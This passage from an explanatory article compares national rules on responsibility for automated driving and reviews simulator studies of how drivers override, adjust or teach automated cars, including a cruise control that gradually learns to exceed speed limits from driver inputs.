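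Britain has moved some of the responsibility from the driver to a company. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. Some will have a "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but isn't controlling the vehicle. While the automation drives, that person is immune from prosecution for most driving offences, including speeding. If they take control, they are responsible for the driving from then on.

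The Act requires an authorised vehicle to drive with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This standard does not permit speeding, but it also does not treat every brief excess as proof that the vehicle is unfit. A supervising driver using FSD gets no immunity, because the Act protects only users of authorised self-driving vehicles. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from 2026 and to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

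The immunity could affect overriding, because a user-in-charge who presses the accelerator to gain a few km/h would take over the legal risk from the company. Liability for a serious crash might deter more people than the small fine in the virtual parking experiment did, provided they understand as they press the pedal that they are becoming liable.

The United States has no comparable national law. No federal safety standard specifically forbids a Level 2 system to exceed the speed limit, although NHTSA can seek a recall if it considers the system's behaviour a safety defect. State traffic law applies to the driver. The rules for driverless cars vary by state. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic enforcement. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of non-compliance, an option the officers in San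 Bruno did not have.

China also holds the driver responsible when a Level 2 system is on. In February 2026 its Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a drunk man who had left the driving to an assistance system, and confirmed that the person who switches on such a system is still the driver. The government issued a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and planned to apply it from 2027. The draft focuses on keeping drivers attentive, for example by detecting whether their hands are on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

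In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 cars for particular roads in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h, and Chongqing, at up to 50 km/h. Local rules cover some driverless cars. When an automated car breaks a traffic rule in Shenzhen, police deal with the driver, or with the owner or manager if nobody was driving. An owner who has paid for a crash can seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

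| Rules | Who may override | May the automation exceed the limit? | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (Level 2) | The driver | Only if the driver sets a higher speed or presses the accelerator | The driver |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | The person in the driving seat, except where the input would cause a collision | No | Depends on national law |
| EU speed assistance | The driver | The driver controls the speed and can exceed the limit | The driver |
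| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The user-in-charge, if there is one | No permission to, but the Act tolerates a low risk of infractions | The authorised company or a licensed operator, until a user takes control |
| United States, Level 2 | The driver | No specific federal ban | The driver |
| United States, driverless | Usually nobody inside | State traffic law applies | Depends on the state |
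| China, Level 2 | The driver | Traffic law applies | The driver |

If the driver in Parker had been in an authorised self-driving vehicle in Britain, "I wasn't driving" could have been a complete defence to a charge of speeding, unless the vehicle's data showed a foot on the accelerator.

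## Trials of designs that give users a say

The law determines who is responsible for the driving, but it leaves manufacturers considerable freedom over what the person inside can change. Researchers have tested designs ranging from a display that has no effect on the driving to a cruise control that gradually adopts its driver's speeds. Nearly all the tests took place in simulators, most with a few dozen people. Researchers usually measured whether people were happier or intervened less, which doesn't show whether the driving became safer.

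### A display that drivers could check

In a 2022 experiment by Woide and colleagues, a simulated car drove at 100 km/h along a country road in thick fog, with visibility of 50 m, and pulled out to overtake a slower vehicle. The manoeuvre appeared reckless but was safe, because the car's simulated radar worked through fog and the car could always abandon the manoeuvre. The researchers asked participants to intervene whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. If participants held the brake until they heard a sound, the car dropped back behind the slower vehicle.

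Half of the 28 participants had a display that showed the road ahead and any oncoming traffic from above. Half of those with the display and half of those without it met oncoming cars, which made four groups of seven. Each person experienced four overtaking manoeuvres. Participants with both the display and oncoming traffic could see a car on the screen and then watch it emerge from the fog at the expected moment. They rejected 18% of the manoeuvres, while the other three groups rejected 68%.

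Participants who had the display but met no oncoming cars trusted the automated car less than those without a display. They saw an empty lane on the screen but had never seen it show an oncoming car, so they couldn't tell whether the lane was clear or the radar had missed something. Woide and colleagues recommend keeping such a display on throughout the trip, so that drivers have seen it work before they need it.

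With only seven people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, combining the display with oncoming traffic cut the odds of a rejection by about 95%, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 14% to more than 99%. Stress also fell with familiarity, from an average of 48 on a 100-point scale at the first manoeuvre to 24 at the fourth, whether or not people had the display.

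A display like this could also produce too much trust. A radar that missed half of all oncoming cars would still detect four in a row about 6% of the time, so a driver who has watched it succeed four times can conclude only that it is probably better than that. The simulated radar never failed, so any trust participants gained in it was justified. On a real road, a few correct detections could persuade a driver to accept a manoeuvre they should have rejected.

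The car in the fog seemed too bold, so the experiment did not test whether such a display would make drivers more patient with a cautious car.

### Calling off a manoeuvre

Stampf and colleagues summarise a later experiment in which Woide and other researchers compared three degrees of control over an overtaking manoeuvre. One system accepted no input, another let people abort by holding the brake or pressing a touchscreen button, and the third let them take over and drive manually. People felt about as much in control when they could abort as when they could take over, and they preferred being able to abort.

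This suggests that many drivers take over because it is the only way to prevent one manoeuvre, not because they particularly want to drive. An abort button lets them prevent it without the unsteady steering that can follow a takeover.

But an abort button can only make the car more cautious. A driver stuck behind a lorry needs a button for the opposite request, such as "overtake now", and the car must be able to refuse if the lane isn't clear. Neither experiment tested what happens when the driver wants to break the law.

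Drivers can also help a car when it cannot decide alone what to do. *Should I stay or Should I go* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2022) reports a test with 27 drivers in which the car proposed a manoeuvre and carried it out only if the driver approved. Drivers could also shift the car's position in its lane without taking over, and they preferred to do this with the steering wheel rather than a touchscreen. Such a design would suit cases in which the driver can see further than the sensors can reach.

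### Settings for driving style

Adjustable settings let a driver who dislikes the car's general driving style change it, instead of repeatedly pressing an approval or abort button. Shah and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, describe an experiment by Trende and colleagues (2019) from the same research group. Trende's team defined defensive, relaxed and sporty styles for motorway driving by varying the car's speed, following distance, sideways acceleration and merging distance. Participants could adjust these values on a screen. Most settled on a stable combination, and many chose one of the ready-made styles.

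Shah and colleagues then tested whether people choose settings that match their own driving. Fourteen participants drove manually on a motorway in a simulator with a real car cabin on a moving platform. They then rode in automated mode and used a screen in the centre console to adjust the driving, such as how close the car got to a slower vehicle before overtaking and how far ahead of that vehicle it got before starting to move back.

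Participants chose settings that made the car drive more slowly, more smoothly and nearer the centre of the lane than they had driven themselves, and keep longer time gaps. This agrees with the rating experiments in which people preferred a car that drove somewhat more gently than they did. It is better evidence in one respect, because participants could choose from many combinations of settings instead of rating a few that the researchers had selected.

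However, some of the difference may come from the software. Participants could not set the car to drift in its lane or accelerate unevenly, as human drivers do, so automated driving would probably have been smoother and better centred at almost any setting. The lower speeds and longer gaps are more convincing evidence of what people wanted.

Shah and colleagues go further and conclude that people's preferences were often the inverse of their own driving. They base this on cosine similarity, a measure that is negative when two sets of numbers tend to lie on opposite sides of an average. For example, one person might drive at 130 km/h and choose 115 for the car, while another drives at 120 and chooses 105. The average of all four speeds is 117.5. Both people drive above it and choose a speed below it, so both get a negative score, even though the faster driver also chose the higher speed for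 the car. The researchers do not say whether they calculated separate averages for manual and automated driving. If they used a single average, the negative scores show only that most people wanted the car to drive more gently than they did, which the simpler comparisons already showed.

Neither experiment tested whether settings reduce overrides. Settings should reduce overrides by drivers who dislike the car's general driving style, but a driver who dislikes only its speed on one bend would have to change the setting before the bend and change it back afterwards. Supervising drivers also have to watch the road, and at 100 km/h the car travels 56 m during a two-second glance at a screen.

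### Sharing the steering wheel

A driver can correct the steering without looking at a screen if the car lets the driver steer while it is steering too. In a simulator experiment by George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 24 people tried two ways of combining a driver's steering with the car's.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply torque, or turning force, to the wheel at the same time. The driver feels which way the automation is steering and can yield to it or push against it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. When the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres, roughly the weight of a small apple at the rim of an ordinary wheel, the automation gave up the steering. It started to take the steering back once the driver had applied less than that for a second.

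Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and had no pedals. The car held 50 km/h on a two-way country road, where participants had to overtake slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. On every automated trip, the car also steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and participants had to correct it to avoid a crash. The researchers had told them that the automation might fail in this way. Each person made four trips with each type of control and one trip with manual steering.

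The researchers measured how strongly the driver and the automation worked against each other:

$$C = -\,\tau_{\text{driver}}\,\tau_{\text{car}}$$

Here $\tau$ is torque, with opposite signs for left and right. If the driver pushes left with 1 newton metre and the automation pushes right with 0.5, the conflict $C$ is 0.5. The researchers ignored torques below 0.2 newton metres.

On trips with more steering conflict, participants agreed less that the automated vehicle "understood my intentions" (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The researchers had predicted 15 such links between behaviour and ratings and confirmed only this one, which would remain significant after correction for 15 tests. The number of takeovers had no detectable relationship with feeling understood. Drivers may mind correcting a car less than having it resist them, although 24 participants are too few to rule out an effect of takeovers.

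The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it did not understand any of the drivers. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by weakening the steering resistance, without making the car respond any better to what they want. A car that yields to a light touch may still be heading for a motorcyclist, and George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not prove that someone has meaningful human control.

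Participants reacted sooner to the failures with shared control than with traded control and kept a larger time margin before a collision. They also tended to rate shared control higher for safety, trust and how much control they had. Part of the difference in reaction time could come from how the researchers measured it. They counted a reaction as starting when the two torques began to conflict under shared control, but when the automation lost authority under traded control.

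Sharing the wheel did not always make people feel more responsible. One participant felt less responsible when the wheel seemed to force them into a movement, and another felt less responsible after taking their hands off the wheel during traded control. On average, participants felt highly responsible under both shared and traded control, even though the car had caused the danger.

The experiment provides no evidence about drivers who find a car too slow, because nobody could change the speed and every trip required an override. It also does not show what happens when the driver is wrong. Minimizing conflict is not always the best design, because resistance from the wheel is useful when a driver steers towards a car in their blind spot, even if it makes them feel misunderstood.

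*Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance* (2022) also supports shared control, which was the safest and most acceptable form of help with overtaking in that experiment. The researchers attribute this to its longer, smoother transitions between driver and automation.

Some production cars already work in a similar way. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated cars, Ford's and Nissan's systems kept helping while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. AutoConnectedCar's *Human Drivers in Self-Driving Vehicles Need Nudges* (2024) reports that many owners whose cars lacked this feature assumed they had it. Such an owner might nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole and wrongly expect the car to keep steering. Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggested that systems that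 cut out may also discourage drivers from intervening, because switching them back on is a nuisance.

### A cruise control that learns from its driver

All these designs require drivers either to find the right setting or to indicate what they want on every trip. Schwager and colleagues instead wrote software that learns from overrides. It adjusts the speed of Porsche's predictive cruise control at particular places on a route, because earlier data had shown that drivers consistently intervene in a few bends but not in others that look much the same.

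The software does not simply copy the driver, because people react late and then overcorrect. After each trip, it changes the planned speed wherever the driver used a pedal:

1. It stretches the override backwards along the road, to cover the moments before the driver reacted.
2. It adjusts the speeds in the stretched section so that they join up with the speed the car was really doing at its new starting point.
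3. It averages the result with the speed the car had planned.
4. It smooths the average to remove sudden changes.
5. It uses the new plan on the next trip, and repeats the process if the driver intervenes again.

The stretching follows the formula

$$d_i' = d_i - \alpha\,(d_n - d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is a point in the override, $d_n$ is the point where it ended, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If a driver pressed the accelerator from 200 m to 260 m along the road, the end stays at 260 m and the start moves back by half the length of the press, to 170 m. The software moves the start by no more than the car travels in three seconds, and by less near sharp bends.

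If the driver changes the set speed with the speed lever, the software copies the new speed without averaging. If the driver does this soon after passing a speed limit sign, the software applies the change to the whole stretch of road with that limit.

In a test of the software, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a simulated 4.5 km country road on a moving platform. They first used the ordinary cruise control, making two trips on which they could intervene and one on which they could not, and then rated it. They then did the same with the learning version, which started with what it had learned from their second trip and updated itself after each drive.

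| Measure | Ordinary version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1–5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speeds and braking (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Time with a pedal pressed | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

General satisfaction rose by 0.58 points, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.8. Satisfaction with the speed profile rose more, and 40 of the 43 participants rated it higher. The researchers had told participants that the cars adapted to them in some way, but had not explained how the two versions differed.

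All participants drove the ordinary version first because the learning version needed data from it. They therefore had more practice with the simulator and the road when they rated the learning version, which could have made them more comfortable and less inclined to intervene. The researchers could check this by having another group rate the ordinary version twice.

The fall in set-speed interventions also depends on how the researchers defined an intervention. They counted all the time the ordinary version spent at a speed the driver had set, but not the time the learning version drove at the same speed by itself. The learning version saved the driver some effort but did not make the car go slower.

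### How the car learns to speed

Suppose the car plans to drive at 50 km/h along a straight road, and the driver always uses the accelerator to hold 60. Ignoring the stretching and smoothing, the software plans 55 km/h for the second trip, 57.5 for the third and 58.75 for the fourth. In general, if $b_0$ is the original speed and $u$ is the speed the driver wants, the plan after $k$ trips is

$$b_k = u - \frac{u - b_0}{2^k}$$

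The gap between the planned speed and the driver's speed halves on each trip. If 50 km/h is the legal limit, the car has learned to exceed it. Schwager and colleagues designed the original function to stay within the limit, but they describe no such restriction on what the new version learns. They mention that it could exceed a 70 km/h limit because of earlier interventions.

The result depends heavily on how the driver behaves:

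| What the driver does | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds 60 km/h with the pedal | 50 | 55 | 57.5 | 58.75 |
| Holds 60 km/h once, then leaves the car alone | 50 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Always drives 10 km/h faster than the plan | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Sets 60 km/h once with the lever | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The table shows the car's planned speed at the start of each trip, in km/h. A parent who sped up once because they were late for the nursery would make the car drive at 55 on every later trip until someone corrected it. The software treats an absence of overrides as approval, although the driver may not have noticed the speed. A driver who always wants to go faster than the car could push the planned speed up without limit, because the driver's preferred speed would rise with it.

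Mistakes are slow to undo. If the planned speed rises from 50 to 55 by accident and the driver brakes to 50, the next planned speed is 52.5 and the one after that is 51.25. Braking also switches off the cruise control, so the driver has to restart it after each correction. Some participants were irritated that a speed the car had learned from an unintended press was so hard to remove.

A car that learns its speed from the driver can also speed on trips when the driver hasn't chosen to. On the fourth trip, it may exceed the limit because of what the driver did last week, even if they don't touch the accelerator. If the car doesn't keep a separate profile for each driver, it may speed when somebody else borrows it, and the law would still hold the borrower responsible even though they never chose to speed.

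### Caps, filters and messages

The most direct remedy is to cap the learned speed at the limit. In the example, the plan would stay at 50 km/h, and the driver would have to keep pressing the accelerator on every trip. The software could still learn gentler braking or a different speed in bends.

A speed cap would rule out some common wishes, such as the Porsche driver's preference for later, smoother braking before a lower limit. A car that starts braking 100 m before the sign, instead of 197 m, has to brake about twice as hard to slow from 100 to 70 km/h in time. It can brake both later and more gently only if it passes the sign above the limit. The cap would also be wrong wherever the car's map has the wrong limit, so drivers would need a way to report errors.

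Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that drivers accept intervention more readily in safety-critical situations, so on an ordinary commute drivers may not welcome a cap on what the car learns. But such a cap is much milder than blocking the pedals, since the driver can still go faster by pressing the accelerator.

Another remedy is to sort overrides by cause before learning from them. The cruise control could handle everything on the simulated road, so every intended override reflected a preference. Real roads also contain things it cannot handle, such as red lights and crossing traffic, and Schwager and colleagues noted in their earlier study of commuters that simple assistance systems often cannot detect when they have left their operational design domain. If a driver brakes for a red light that the car cannot detect, the car could learn to slow down at that junction even when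 the light is green.

Sorting takeovers takes a lot of work. Wang and Zhou used software rules to flag the likely turns, lane changes and stops, but people then had to check the videos and vehicle signals. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, so software that analyzed only the moments after the switch-off could miss what the driver had objected to.

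Schwager and colleagues report that neural networks have separated necessary overrides from voluntary ones in the commuters' data. They also propose collecting data from several trips and having the car learn only where a driver intervenes consistently. This would remove accidental presses and most of the effect of one hurried morning. However, if a commuter speeds on the same road every day, those overrides are both voluntary and consistent, so filtering would not stop the car from learning to speed and might even make the learning more accurate. Manufacturers would also need to cap the speeds the car can learn.

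The participants' most common criticism was that the car changed its behaviour without any indication. The dashboard could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove at another speed. Several people rated the ordinary version higher overall for this reason, although they preferred the learning version's speeds. They suggested an icon or a short text to explain what the car was doing.

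Manufacturers could go further and have the car ask before saving anything. After several similar trips, the car could offer to take a bend more slowly from then on, and the driver could accept or decline. The car would then store a setting that the driver had chosen and could delete, rather than learning silently. Drivers would also get more messages, so the car should probably ask when it is parked. Researchers would have to test whether drivers read the question or just press "yes".

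### Asking for what you want

Speech lets people make requests that a pedal press can't express, such as more speed on the straights but gentler cornering. Talk2Drive, an early system from researchers at Purdue University, used a large language model to turn spoken requests into settings for a real car's driving software. A person could ask the car to drive faster or just say they were in a hurry. The researchers reported fewer takeovers in their field tests. Language models have improved greatly since then, so those tests are now mainly of historical interest.

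Later researchers have used language models for more of the driving. Feng reviews systems that use them to reason about manoeuvres, remember earlier trips and mediate between a human's plan and the car's. In some designs, the language model makes high-level decisions and a separate component controls the car. This could be useful for preference overrides, because the separate component could reject a request for a gap that was too short, however persuasively the person had asked.

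The main difficulty is often working out what the user means. "I'm in a hurry" could be a request for a higher speed, shorter gaps, more overtaking or a different route. Asking for clarification takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 69 m during a five-second exchange. Feng recommends designing the conversation and the driving together, so that the car has a safe course of action while it waits for an answer.

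Feng also separates what a person wants from what they are able to do. A car may have an accurate record that its driver likes assertive driving, but this is no evidence that the driver is paying attention now. Even a driver who says "I'm ready" when asked to take over may only be trying to cooperate. The distinction matters most in Level 3 cars, where someone watching a film may need to resume driving, but supervising drivers can be inattentive too. Granting a preference for shorter gaps is riskier if the driver is looking at a phone.

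A single voice could also make it harder for people to judge a car's abilities separately. If it gives good advice about restaurants, people might trust it more to change lanes. Feng presents this as a possibility to test, and suggests varying the quality of the advice and the driving separately. Tests should measure what people then let the car do, since someone can enjoy talking to a car without having a good reason to rely on it.

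### What a rider could have instead of pedals

Riders in some of Waymo's taxis can talk to a voice assistant, but the assistant cannot change how the car drives. Feng points out that riders can state goals and negotiate with a car even though they have no duty to drive. The operator then has to decide which requests to grant.

Requests for gentler driving are the easiest to grant. A rider who feels sick or is holding a baby could ask for slower bends, and the operator would seldom have a safety reason to refuse, provided the car did not obstruct other traffic. Requests to go faster need firmer limits. The operator could let riders choose brisk but not dangerous driving by offering a range of speeds and gaps that it had already tested and that stayed within the law, much like the settings in the German experiments.

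Riders in automated taxis could also have an abort button. Similarly, in the fog experiment by Woide and colleagues, the automated car needed no human driver, and participants used the brake pedal only to signal that they wanted to call off the overtaking. The taxi would have to ignore the button once aborting had become more dangerous than finishing, and should tell the rider why. When the rider objects because they have seen something, such as a police officer directing traffic, the taxi could slow down and refer the question to the operator's staff.

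A taxi operator could save each rider's preferences for later trips. It couldn't learn these from pedal presses, so it would have to ask riders or provide buttons for "faster" and "gentler". People sharing a taxi might want different things, for example if one was late for a train and another felt carsick. The operator could give priority to the gentler request, because a gentler ride would delay the late passenger by a minute or two, while a faster one might make the other passenger ill.

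No published trial appears to have let riders of a driverless taxi on a public road adjust its driving in these ways. An operator could run one by giving a random half of its riders a choice of two lawful driving styles and comparing their ratings, requests to stop and later bookings with those of the other half. It could also assign some of the other riders a style at random, to separate the value of choosing from the value of the style.
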